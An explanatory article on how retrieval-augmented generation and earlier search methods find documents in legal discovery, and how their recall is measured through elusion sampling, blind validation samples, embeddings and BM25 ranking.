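# Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Legal Discovery: How It Searches Large Document Collections and How Its Reliability Is Assessed

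## What legal discovery asks of a document search

Discovery is the stage of a civil lawsuit in which each side must give the other the documents relevant to the dispute. When companies sue each other, those documents are scattered among hundreds of thousands or even millions of emails, reports, spreadsheets and chat messages, and lawyers have used search software to find them since at least the 1970s. The newest software answers questions, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A lawyer types a question such as "When did the engineers first hear about the fault?", the software retrieves a limited number of passages close in meaning to the question, and a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) writes an answer from those passages, with references to the documents. How far a lawyer can rely on the answer depends a good deal on the purpose of the search.

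### The duty to hand over documents

*Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) describes e-discovery as the process by which one party to a lawsuit obtains relevant evidence that another party holds in electronic form. The requesting party asks for the evidence, and the producing party searches its own files and hands over documents. In most commercial cases, each side does both. In American legal usage, the material is "electronically stored information" and the people whose mailboxes, laptops and phones hold it are "custodians." A search usually begins with an argument over which custodians and years to include.

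A document is responsive if it falls within the other side's request. The producing party must hand it over unless it is privileged or otherwise exempt. Privilege mainly protects confidential exchanges between lawyer and client and, under the separate "work product" doctrine, material prepared for the lawsuit. According to GW Law's *Glossary of Common E-Discovery Terms*, a party that withholds documents on these grounds describes them in a privilege log, and the two sides often sign a clawback agreement in case one of them produces a privileged document by mistake. Cost also limits this duty. In US federal courts, discovery covers nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, according to the summary of Rule 26(b)(1) in ComplexDiscovery's *Relativity puts a chatbot on the matter record* (2026).

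England calls the same stage disclosure, and its commercial courts limit it more strictly. The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 57AD*, in force since October 2022, defines a document as any record of any description, including voicemail, text messages, metadata and deleted files. A party must disclose the documents it knows to be adverse, meaning those that damage its own case or help its opponent's, even if the court never orders a search. Each side must also normally supply the key documents it relies on, and those its opponent needs to understand the case it has to meet, with its written claim or defense. Neither side can assume that the court will order the other to search for more. The judge chooses among five models, from Model A, which covers only known adverse documents, to Model E, a wide search that includes documents that might lead to others. The court reserves Model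 E for exceptional cases. Any search must be "reasonable and proportionate", and the parties must discuss limits by custodian, date and keyword, as well as any use of review software.

In both systems, the producing party searches for documents that may cause it to lose the case, in a collection that the requesting party cannot see. If the search misses half of those documents, the requesting party usually has no way of knowing.

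### Three tasks

Production is therefore the most demanding task for which a lawyer uses search. The producing party owes its opponent the responsive documents as a whole, not just a few good examples. Because of proportionality, the search doesn't have to be perfect, but one that misses most of the responsive documents has failed, however useful the ones it found.

Lawyers also search to learn the facts. Early in a case, they want to know what happened, who was involved and whether to fight or settle. Later, when the other side's production arrives, they have to make sense of many documents written by strangers. Users who tested Everlaw's question-answering tool Deep Dive described both uses, as well as preparing to question witnesses, at a company event that the legal technology site LawSites covered in October 2025. For these purposes, a few key documents may be enough. If ten emails show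 that a manager knew of a defect, a lawyer who has found the two clearest can already question the manager about it, and the other eight add little.

This tolerance does not extend to a lawyer who asks whether anyone warned the board and is told that nobody did, because that lawyer relies on the completeness of the search as heavily as a producing party does. The same event included an example of a search with almost no room for error. A team at the insurer Geico had 48 hours to answer a business question from tens of thousands of contracts, and found one relevant contract among 50,000. The team used tools that classify documents and extract data from them, not Deep Dive.

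In practice the tasks also overlap. Julie Brown of the law firm Vorys told the audience that, with a week left before a production was due, the firm had used Deep Dive on a collection of two million documents to catch those that other methods had missed. This is a sensible use because every responsive document it finds helps, but the firm cannot learn from it how many remain.

### Keyword search and the STAIRS study

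The oldest method is linear review, in which people read every document. *AI and the evolution of document review and production* (McQuillen and McCann, 2026) puts the pace of a human reviewer at 40 to 70 documents an hour. At 50 an hour, a million documents take 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's working time. Keyword search reduced the reading. People read only the documents that match a Boolean query, which combines words with "and", "or" and "not".

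Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how well full-text search worked in a real lawsuit. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, which a company had assembled for its defense. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) later identified the suit as a $237 million dispute over the construction of San Francisco's BART rail system. The software was IBM's STAIRS, then among the most advanced full-text search systems on the market.

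The two principal defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned each request into queries and sent the resulting documents to the lawyer who had made it. The lawyer graded each document and could ask for as many further searches as needed. The lawyers had said beforehand that they needed at least 75 percent of the relevant documents for each request, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met that standard.

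Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved collection that seemed likely to be rich in relevant documents, and had the lawyers grade them without telling them that these were not ordinary search results. They scored 40 of the requests this way and used the other 11 to check the method. On average, the searches had found 20 percent of the relevant documents, with a range from 2.8 to 78.7 percent. These figures are upper limits because they leave out any relevant documents that the searches missed outside the sampled parts.

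The cause was mostly vocabulary. One request concerned an accident, and the queries combined that word with the relevant names. People who wrote critically about the event called it an accident, but those involved, who might have been to blame, tended to call it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that led to further relevant documents. They spent more than 40 hours tracing one piece of equipment through five different names, and stopped because they ran out of time.

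In a large collection, a single common word returns thousands of documents, so the searcher adds words to narrow the results, and each added word also excludes some relevant documents. Suppose the searcher has a 70 percent chance of thinking of any given term, and the term has a 70 percent chance of appearing in a relevant document. A query requiring five such terms then finds a relevant document with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. This estimate is too low because it treats the terms as independent, when words about the same subject tend to appear together, but requiring more terms still reduces the chance of finding a relevant document.

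The lawyers were experienced and had worked on the case from the start, yet they believed they had more than 75 percent of the relevant documents. They saw only what the searches returned, and on average 79 percent of those documents were relevant. Blair and Maron tested whether this high share had led the lawyers to think the results were complete, and found only weak evidence. In searches that satisfied the lawyer at the first attempt, a somewhat higher share of the results was relevant, 85.4 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also could not show that the paralegals were the problem. When a lawyer personally repeated five of the searches, average recall (the share of relevant documents found) was 15.2 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for the paralegals, a difference that could be due to chance.

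Salton (1986), whose earlier experiments had favored automatic text searching, did not think the result counted against full-text search. In a passage Blair quotes, he held that this level of performance was typical of working retrieval systems and even rather good. IBM had claimed recall of 80 to 90 percent, based on internal studies. The study covers one collection and one program, so its 20 percent recall does not predict how a modern tool will perform. But Salton's reply should not reassure lawyers, since it implies that other systems of the time were missing as much. The city on the other side of the case was also unaware of how much the search had missed. By Blair's account, the city settled partly because the defense had convinced it that the defense had the better command of the documents.

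A few documents can be enough for fact-finding, but the people doing it sometimes want many more. The lawyers in this study wanted three quarters of all the relevant documents, even though they were building a defense rather than producing documents for the other side.

### Classifiers and per-document AI review

Technology-assisted review (TAR) replaced guessing search words with learning from examples. Lawyers mark a set of documents as responsive or not, and a program called a classifier learns from those decisions how to sort the rest. By 2013 the method was established enough that The Sedona Conference added a section on it to its *Best Practices Commentary on the Use of Search and Information Retrieval Methods*. In *A Tour of Technology-Assisted Review*, Grossman and Cormack trace the term's spread to their own 2011 article and complain that people now apply it to very different tools.

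Early versions trained the classifier once, on an initial "seed set". Under active learning, training continues throughout the review. In the usual workflow, as McQuillen and McCann describe it, reviewers code perhaps 500 to 1,000 documents and the software ranks the rest. The reviewers then read from the top of the ranking, and each decision adjusts it. Once the ranking settles, they read a random sample of the documents ranked as non-responsive to estimate what the review would miss, a step the STAIRS lawyers did not take. Teams commonly stop at an estimated recall of 80 to 85 percent, which reduces their reading by 20 to 40 percent.

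Per-document AI review needs no training examples. Lawyers describe in writing what counts as responsive, and a language model reads and labels every document. Relativity runs one of the large litigation platforms, which are online services where legal teams store, search and review case documents. It made its version of AI review, aiR for Review, generally available in September 2024, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Relativity bets legal teams will talk to their data*. Lower prices are part of the appeal. *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) collected 47 responses, of which 23 gave per-document prices for both AI review and on-site attorney review. Of those 23, 18 put AI review in a lower price band. The sample is small and self-reported, and the prices exclude human checking.

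### Language models and question answering

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. It computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats this until the answer is complete. McQuillen and McCann point out that this differs from looking up a fact in a trusted database. If a lawyer asks when a contract was signed, the model tends to produce a date, because a date normally follows such a question. If the correct date is neither in the text it has to work from nor among the patterns it learned in training, the model may still produce a wrong date because it is a likely continuation. This kind of error is usually called hallucination. Developers train models to reply that they do not know, with mixed success. Because the same process produces both true and false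 sentences, a false one reads just as smoothly, and a lawyer cannot detect the error from the style.

The consequences of a model's error depend on what it has to write. A wrong label can bury an important document, but a reviewer can still open that document and reclassify it, whereas a written answer can report a meeting that never took place. McQuillen and McCann observe that large-scale review usually confines AI to yes-or-no scoring, partly for this reason. RAG reduces the danger by giving the model retrieved passages, which make an answer that agrees with them the most likely continuation. The model still generates that answer token by token, so it can still make claims the passages don't support.

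Litigation platforms have been announcing question-answering products since at least March 2023, when DISCO introduced its chatbot Cecilia. Everlaw tested Deep Dive for eight months on databases that averaged 166,000 documents, and LawSites reported in October 2025 that general release would follow by the end of that year. eDiscovery AI announced in September 2025 that CaseBot had launched, but later said that only founding partners had used it from January 2026 until all customers gained access on May 11. Relativity made aiR Assist generally available in June 2026. In August it announced a more ambitious successor, claiR, planned for early 2027, but did not publish how claiR retrieves documents. Most of these dates come from ComplexDiscovery, whose publisher is also marketing chief of the company that owns CaseBot.

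Unlike per-document review, these tools do not examine every document. Relativity's documentation for aiR Assist, as reported by ComplexDiscovery, warns that the tool searches by similarity, so a response may leave out some documents that match. A lawyer preparing to question a witness can often accept such omissions. A producing party that relied on the tool alone would have a set of good documents but, like the defense lawyers using STAIRS, would not know how many others there were.

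## Recall, precision and elusion

A search that sorts documents into responsive and non-responsive can return documents that nobody asked for and miss documents that the other side should receive. Suppose a company has collected 1,000,000 documents for a lawsuit, and 20,000 of them are responsive. Its search returns 40,000 documents, of which 15,000 are responsive. The remaining 960,000 documents are the discard set.

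| | Responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 15,000 (true positives, TP) | 25,000 (false positives, FP) | 40,000 |
| Discarded | 5,000 (false negatives, FN) | 955,000 (true negatives, TN) | 960,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026) define five measures that lawyers can compute from these counts. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, but the definitions are standard.

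| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Richness | (TP + FN) ÷ all documents | 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2% |
| Recall | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 15,000 ÷ 20,000 = 75% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 15,000 ÷ 40,000 = 37.5% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 50% |
| Elusion | FN ÷ (FN + TN) | 5,000 ÷ 960,000 ≈ 0.52% |

Richness describes the collection, so it doesn't depend on the search tool. Recall matters most to the requesting party, because it will never see the 5,000 missing documents. Recall also matters to the producing party, because in US federal courts its lawyers must certify that they made a reasonable search.

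Precision matters to whoever reads the results. If the producing party reviews all 40,000 documents before handing any over, at 50 documents an hour, the review takes 800 hours, 500 of them on documents that turn out not to be responsive. If it skips the review, its opponent has to read all 40,000 instead, and the producing party has handed over 25,000 documents it had no duty to disclose, some of which may be privileged.

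F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low whenever either is low. It lets readers compare tools by a single number, but it gives the two measures equal weight, which rarely suits discovery. A more cautious search that returned 10,000 documents, 7,500 of them responsive, would have 37.5 percent recall and 75 percent precision. Its F1 would also be 50 percent, although it would miss 12,500 responsive documents instead of 5,000.

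Elusion is the easiest of these measures to misread. A rate of 0.52 percent sounds close to perfect, yet this search missed a quarter of the evidence. Elusion compares the missed documents with the huge discard set, while recall compares them with the much smaller number of responsive documents:

recall = 1 − (elusion × size of discard set) ÷ number of responsive documents

With the figures above, recall is 1 − 5,000 ÷ 20,000, or 75 percent. The same 5,000 missed documents would be half of the responsive documents if the collection held 10,000 of them, and a fifth if it held 25,000. A search that returned nothing would have an elusion of only 2 percent, because the discard set would be the whole collection.

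### Estimating recall from a sample

In a real case, nobody knows how many documents are responsive. An exact count would require reviewing the whole collection without error, so lawyers estimate the number from a random sample, in which every document has the same chance of selection.

Suppose the company's lawyers read 1,500 documents from the discard set and find that 8 are responsive. The estimated elusion is 8 ÷ 1,500, or 0.53 percent. At that rate, the 960,000 discarded documents include about 5,120 missed documents, and the estimated recall is 15,000 ÷ (15,000 + 5,120), or 75 percent. This estimate is almost exactly right, but only by luck, because another sample of the same size could easily have contained 5 or 12 responsive documents.

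A confidence interval shows how much the estimate could be off. To find the exact 95 percent interval, one looks for the highest and lowest true rates that are still reasonably compatible with a count of 8. The upper limit is the rate *p* at which a sample of 1,500 would contain 8 or fewer responsive documents only 2.5 percent of the time:

Σ (k = 0 to 8) C(1500, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁵⁰⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.025

Here C(1500, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from 1,500. Solving the equation by computer gives an upper limit of about 1.05 percent. At that rate, the average sample would contain nearly 16 responsive documents. The lower limit, about 0.23 percent, is the rate at which a sample would contain 8 or more responsive documents only 2.5 percent of the time. If lawyers repeated the sampling many times and computed an interval each time, at least 95 percent of the intervals would contain the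 true rate.

If elusion is 0.23 percent, the search missed about 2,200 relevant documents and its recall is 87 percent, but if elusion is 1.05 percent, it missed about 10,100 and its recall is 60 percent. After 30 hours of reading, the lawyers still cannot tell whether the search missed an eighth of the relevant documents or two fifths.

Even this range assumes that the search found exactly 15,000 responsive documents. In their own example, Ahmadia and colleagues instead treat the total number of responsive documents as known. Their collection of 500,000 documents has an estimated richness of 2 percent, or 10,000 responsive documents, and a sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 10 responsive ones. They calculate a recall of 67 percent, with an interval from 41 to 83 percent. The same method would widen the range in the running example to between 50 and 89 percent. Both calculations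 understate the uncertainty, because the total comes from an earlier sample and the number found depends on reviewers' decisions.

Many lawyers choose a sample size by habit. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, criticizes people for using a 95 percent confidence level and a 5-point margin of error regardless of their data. Those settings require a sample of about 385 documents. In the running example, a sample of that size would contain two responsive documents on average, and about 13 percent of such samples would contain none.

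A fixed margin of error, such as plus or minus 2.5 points, is also misleading when the documents being counted are rare. The blog e-Discovery Team explains that the margin is exact only when half of the documents are of the kind being counted. A sample of about 1,500 has a nominal margin of 2.5 points. Applying that margin to an elusion of 0.53 percent gives a range from below zero to 3 percent. Three percent of the discard set is about 29,000 documents, which is more than the total number of responsive documents in the collection.

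A search can miss many responsive documents even when a sample of the documents it left out contains none. If the true elusion is *p*, a sample of *n* documents contains no responsive ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability equal to 5 percent gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A sample of 385 with no responsive documents is therefore consistent with an elusion of up to 0.78 percent, or about 7,500 missed documents, which would mean a recall of only 67 percent.

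### Why low richness makes recall expensive to estimate

The figure of 385 has a second use, which causes confusion. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that estimating recall to within 5 points takes about 385 *responsive* documents in the sample. Recall is the share of responsive documents that the search finds, so non-responsive documents don't count toward the estimate, but someone still has to read them to rule them out.

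If half the collection is responsive, a random sample of 770 documents is enough. At a richness of 10 percent, the sample must be 3,850 documents, and at 2 percent it must be 19,250, which would take 385 hours to read at the earlier pace. The sample can be somewhat smaller if recall is far from 50 percent. For a recall of 75 percent, about 288 responsive documents are enough, but finding them still means reading about 14,400 documents in the running example. The size of the collection hardly matters, so at a richness of 2 percent, a collection of ten million documents requires about the same sample as one of one million.

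Responsive documents can be much rarer than this. According to Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, the tasks in a well-known 2009 evaluation of legal search had a median richness of 0.6 percent. At that level, an equally narrow interval would require a sample of about 64,000 documents. Lawyers usually accept a wider one. In data from the law firm Redgrave that Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed, a sample of 1,000 documents contained 73 responsive ones, and the estimated recall of 64.4 percent had an interval from 52.3 to 75.3 percent.

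The amount of reading required probably explains much of the appeal of sampling only the discard set. In the running example, a random sample of 3,000 documents from the whole collection would contain about 60 responsive ones. If the search had found 45 of them, the interval for recall would run from about 62 to 85 percent. The sample of 1,500 discarded documents gave a range of nearly the same width for half the reading, but only by assuming, without checking, that the 15,000 documents counted as found were responsive.

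### The argument from low elusion

A producing party that reports a low elusion rate often wants its opponent to conclude that the search was complete. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A random sample of the discard set contained very few responsive documents.
2. So only a tiny share of the discard set is responsive.
3. So the search missed only a small share of the responsive documents.
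4. The reviewers correctly classified the documents that the search did return.
5. The collection contained everything that the party needed to search.
6. So the party found nearly all of the responsive documents.

The result from the sample can be extended to the whole discard set, within the limits of the confidence interval, if whoever read the sample recognized the responsive documents in it. The reader may not have done so. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, observe that the reader is often one of the original reviewers, who knows that the review is almost over and that these documents are supposed to be non-responsive. Such a reader has good reason to mark doubtful documents non-responsive so that the review can end.

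Even if only a tiny share of the discard set is responsive, the party may have missed a large share of the responsive documents. In the running example, both statements about the sample are true, but the statement about recall is false. Elusion supports a conclusion about recall only if the party also reports the size of the discard set and either the richness of the collection or the number of responsive documents found. Ahmadia and colleagues still regard elusion as a useful measure, but they give an example in which an elusion of 5 percent corresponds to a recall of 55 percent.

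An elusion sample does not support the claim about the reviewers. If a reviewer mistakenly marks a responsive email as non-responsive, the company does not produce it, and the sample cannot contain it because the sample is drawn only from unread documents. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, makes this point in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. The opposite mistake also inflates the estimated recall, because each non-responsive document that a reviewer marks as responsive counts as a success. Forrest cites the Redgrave study, in which an elusion sample implied 100 percent recall but a blind sample of the whole collection gave 64 percent.

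Finally, the company may have discarded documents before the measured search began. If keywords first reduced the collection and active learning then searched what remained, a responsive document had to pass both stages. Overall recall is the product of the recall at each stage, provided that the second figure is measured on the documents that survived the first. In Forrest's example, a keyword search with 50 percent recall followed by a review with 70 percent recall finds 35 percent of the responsive documents. The second stage's discard set contains none of the documents that the keywords removed. Hedin and Curtis (2023), in *Model Protocol of ESI*, therefore treat the validation of such "exclusionary steps" separately from the validation of the review. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects more generally to a common double standard, in which lawyers validate the software but not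 keyword culling or manual review.

An elusion sample cannot show that a search was good, but a high elusion rate can expose a very bad one. If the lawyers in the example had found 30 responsive documents among the 1,500, elusion would have been about 2 percent, the same as the richness of the whole collection, and the search would have done no better than picking documents at random. The software company Reveal recommends additional checks, such as measuring precision and recall, in the elusion-test instructions of its *Evaluate Classifier*.

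### Blind samples of the whole collection

The best-known alternative is the validation protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018), an order issued by a federal magistrate judge in January 2018. Maura Grossman, the court-appointed special master, also signed the protocol. It divides the collection into documents that the review identified as responsive, documents that a human reviewer coded as non-responsive, and documents that the software excluded from human review. The producing party draws random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 documents from these groups, respectively, and mixes them. A lawyer who knows the case then codes all 3,000 without seeing which group a document came from or how anyone coded it before.

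Suppose, in the running example, that reviewers read the 40,000 returned documents and coded 15,000 as responsive. The total is right, but the reviewers have rejected 3,000 responsive documents and accepted 3,000 non-responsive ones. Only 12,000 of the 20,000 responsive documents are now in the production, so the true recall of the review is 60 percent. A typical blind sample would give these results:

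| Group | Size | Sample | Responsive in sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded responsive | 15,000 | 500 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Coded non-responsive | 25,000 | 500 | 60 | 3,000 |
| Never reviewed | 960,000 | 2,000 | 10 | 4,800 |

The protocol divides the first estimate by the sum of all three, which gives 12,000 ÷ 19,800, or 61 percent. A party that looked only at the unread documents would divide 15,000 by 19,800 and report 76 percent. Forrest's own hypothetical has a much larger gap, with recall falling from 76 to 37 percent, but it assumes a very poor review in which 40 percent of the documents that reviewers rejected were responsive.

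Blind coding removes a source of bias but not sampling error. Ten responsive documents in a sample of 2,000 are compatible with about 2,300 to 8,800 missed documents among those never reviewed. Because of sampling error alone, the true value behind the 61 percent estimate could be anywhere between 50 and 69 percent.

Along with the recall estimate, the requesting party receives a table of all 3,000 coding decisions and every responsive, non-privileged document in the sample that the company had not already produced or marked for production. It can then see what kinds of documents the review missed. The same rules apply to a purely manual review, with 500 documents sampled from the responsive group and 2,500 from the rest. However, the protocol assumes that the collection is adequate, so the estimate would not reflect the loss if keywords had already removed half of the responsive documents.

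O'Halloran and colleagues compared the two approaches in an Irish lawsuit over the failure of a large insurance company. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents for ten groups of requests, using both a leading provider's active-learning tool and one developed by Grossman and Cormack, who co-wrote the study. For six of the groups, the researchers had both an elusion-based estimate of the provider's recall and a blind estimate based on samples from all parts of the collection. The elusion-based estimate was 16 to 36 percentage points higher for five of the six, including one group at 94 percent against 65 percent and another at 91 percent against 55 percent. For the sixth, it was lower, at 40 percent against 54 percent.

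The researchers attribute the gap partly to biased reviewers, but their own data give this mixed support. When an independent reviewer reread the same elusion samples, estimated recall rose for six groups of requests, fell for three and stayed the same for one. In one case it fell from 91 to 40 percent, and in another it rose from 67 to 93 percent. Each estimate depends on a handful of responsive documents, so a few changed judgments can shift it a lot. The blind samples also had the advantage of drawing separately on documents that only the competing tool had found, where the provider's misses were likely to be. Reviewers' errors therefore may not explain the whole gap.

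Courts have begun to require the broader sample. Judges in the *Uber* and *Insulin Pricing* litigation rejected defendants' proposals to sample only the unread documents and required the approach from the chicken case, according to Forrest, who has advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both.

In *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) argue that a recall estimate is valid only if it rests on independent judgments of relevance, and useful only for comparing methods. In ordinary practice, the same reviewers' decisions are used to train the software, decide when to stop the review and measure its success. The researchers propose two ways to include blind judgments in the review process, so that its recall can be compared with what people would have achieved by reading everything. They illustrate both with the Irish insurance case.

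The comparison helps because recall depends on who decides what is responsive, and competent lawyers often disagree. A strict expert and a lenient one could report very different figures for the same production. If one expert judges both the software-assisted review and a manual one, at least the same standard applies to both. The chicken protocol, by contrast, produces an absolute estimate for a single production. The two sides need that estimate when deciding whether to continue, but it does not show how well a manual review would have scored.

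Ahmadia and colleagues accept blind coding but for most cases prefer a simpler design, a single random sample of the whole reviewed collection. They would also add a second pass. After coding the sample blind, the readers look at the documents on which they disagreed with the original review and may change their answers. This can correct the readers' mistakes, but they also learn which answer would improve the score. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore recommend logging every change, so that an opponent who obtained the log could recalculate recall from the first, blind answers.

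### Why no fixed recall target exists

The chicken order describes a recall estimate of 70 to 80 percent as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of" an adequate review, although lawyers often speak of 75 or 80 percent as a pass mark. The order says that a lower figure does not prove a review inadequate, nor a higher one prove it adequate. The decision also depends on what the review missed, because recall counts each document once, however important it is. At 75 percent recall in the example, the requesting party loses little if the 5,000 missing documents are mostly copies of an industry newsletter, but a lot if they include the only emails in which engineers discussed a fault.

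Cost is another reason. Raising recall from 75 to 85 percent in the example means finding 2,000 more responsive documents, which are harder to find than the first 15,000. O'Halloran and colleagues told their reviewers to stop once fewer than 5 percent of the documents in three successive batches of 200 were responsive. At a rate of 5 percent, reviewers read 20 documents for each responsive one they find, so finding another 2,000 would take 40,000 readings, as many as the whole review so far. That may be proportionate in a billion-dollar dispute but excessive in a small employment case. Cormack and Grossman recommend looking at how quickly the yield is falling, which shows how many more responsive documents another hour of reading would find.

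A strict threshold would also be hard to enforce. With samples of the usual size, a search whose true recall is exactly 75 percent will produce an estimate below 75 percent about half the time. A party that must reach a certain number can also choose a more flattering way to measure recall instead of improving its search. O'Halloran and colleagues warn of this, although they treat recall of 75 percent or more as reasonably high.

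Without any standard, a producing party could stop whenever it liked and defend the result afterwards. Ahmadia and colleagues suggest that the parties agree before the review on what they will measure and, where appropriate, when the review may stop. They advise caution about promising a specific figure and recommend that any such promise include a procedure for changing it if the documents are not as expected.

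## Semantic embeddings and the ranking of documents

Unlike a classifier, which sorts documents, a question-answering tool ranks passages and gives only the top few to the language model. A responsive email ranked ten-thousandth therefore has no effect on the answer.

### From files to vectors

Before anyone can ask a question, the software has to extract the text from emails, spreadsheets and scanned pages, using optical character recognition for the scans. It usually also records the sender, the date and which email each attachment belonged to. If it cannot extract any text from a file, it leaves that file out of the index.

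The software then cuts the text into chunks. An embedding contains the same number of values whether it represents one line or fifty pages, so a single embedding of a long contract would blend dozens of subjects. Embedding models also accept only a limited amount of text at once. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested three search methods on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Two of them used only the first 512 tokens of each email, or roughly 400 words, so later text could not affect their rankings.

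The consulting firm Ankura used much longer chunks in a test on the public emails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. Mao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Retrieval Methods in Azure AI Search*, cut more than 290,000 documents into 491,482 chunks of 2,000 tokens, each repeating the last 500 tokens of the one before. Because of this overlap, a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk usually appears whole in the next.

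Chunk size strongly affects search results. In *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025) tested chunks of 200, 500 and 800 characters on questions about contracts and privacy policies, adding a short summary of the source document to each chunk. On average, the search found 23 percent of the text that answered the question with 200-character chunks, 42 percent with 500 and 43 percent with 800. Increasing the size from 500 to 800 characters reduced the share of retrieved text that was relevant from 11 to 8 percent. In *All for law and law for all*, Keisha, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that splitting documents at natural breaks such as paragraphs generally worked better than splitting at a fixed length, though not with every embedding model.

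Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Ankura uses OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which produces 1,536 numbers per chunk. Developers typically train such models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training adjusts the model until the vectors of matching texts point in similar directions and those of unrelated texts do not. A person cannot interpret the individual numbers.

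The software builds the index once, storing each vector with a reference to its document. When a lawyer asks a question, the software embeds only the question and compares the resulting vector with the stored ones.

### Finding the closest chunks

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors A and B:

cos(A, B) = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + … + AₙBₙ) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

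Here ‖A‖ is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The result is 1 when both vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose embeddings had only three values and the question "When did the engineers first hear about the fault?" had the vector (2, 1, 0).

| Chunk | Vector | Calculation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The valve cracked again in testing." | (4, 3, 0) | 11 ÷ (2.24 × 5) | 0.98 |
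| "Our engineers have won an award." | (1, 0, 2) | 2 ÷ (2.24 × 2.24) | 0.40 |
| "Lunch on Friday?" | (0, 1, 3) | 1 ÷ (2.24 × 3.16) | 0.14 |

The email about the valve ranks first, although it shares no important word with the question. The scores only put the chunks in order, so its score of 0.98 does not mean that it is 98 percent likely to be responsive. Some chunk always ranks first, even if the collection contains nothing on the subject.

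An exact search computes this score for every chunk. In Ankura's collection, that takes about 755 million multiplications per question (491,482 × 1,536), which a modern computer handles easily. With hundreds of millions of chunks and many users, exact search becomes slow and requires a lot of computing power, so large systems use approximate nearest-neighbor search. One version groups the chunks into clusters in advance, compares the question with the center of each cluster, and searches only the closest clusters. If the software searches 10 of 1,000 equal-sized clusters, it skips 99 percent of the chunks.

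This shortcut sometimes misses a very close chunk because the chunk lies just inside a cluster that the software did not search. Searching more clusters reduces these misses but takes longer. Engineers call the share of the truly closest chunks that the shortcut finds "recall", which is confusing in a legal setting, where recall means the share of responsive documents found. An index with 98 percent recall in the engineers' sense may still miss most of the responsive documents, because even an exact search would miss those whose vectors are far from the question's.

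### Keyword ranking, hybrid search and reranking

The main alternative to embeddings is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that ranks documents by the words they share with the question. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) notes that researchers still use it as the baseline for newer methods. Unlike the Boolean queries in the STAIRS study, it doesn't exclude a document for lacking one of the words. It adds up a score for each word *t* of the question:

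score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for rare words. In its simplest form, it is the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million documents, a case number found in 10 of them has a weight of 11.5, while "meeting", found in 200,000, has a weight of 1.6. The rest of the formula depends on *f*, the number of times the word occurs in the document, and L, the document's length relative to the average. The settings k₁ and *b* control how much each matters. With k₁ = 1, ten mentions in a document of average length count 1.8 times as much as one, so a document can't reach the top just by repeating a word.

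BM25 fails when the document and the question use different words. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) replaced the key terms in a small test collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, while the embedding model Qwen3's score fell by 39 percent. Embeddings therefore reduce the vocabulary problem that Blair and Maron found, but do not eliminate it.

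Exact wording can also be the best clue to relevance in legal texts. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) gives a hand-picked example of a search for cited legal paragraphs, in which BM25 placed every correct paragraph among its top five results and ada-002 placed none. But over 776 questions about contracts and privacy policies, Keisha and colleagues found that cosine similarity did better than BM25. On the Enron emails, the best of the three methods in *Lost in the Request* combined lexical and semantic search by using a neural network to set the weights of individual words.

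Hybrid search runs both keyword and vector searches and merges their results. Because BM25 scores and cosines are on different scales, many systems combine ranks instead of scores, using reciprocal rank fusion. A chunk typically gets 1 ÷ (60 + rank) from each list that includes it, and these values are added. If each list has 50 places, any chunk on both lists outranks every chunk on only one. A chunk ranked fiftieth on both scores 2 ÷ 110, or 0.018, while a chunk ranked first on the keyword list but missing from the vector list scores 1 ÷ 61, or 0.016.

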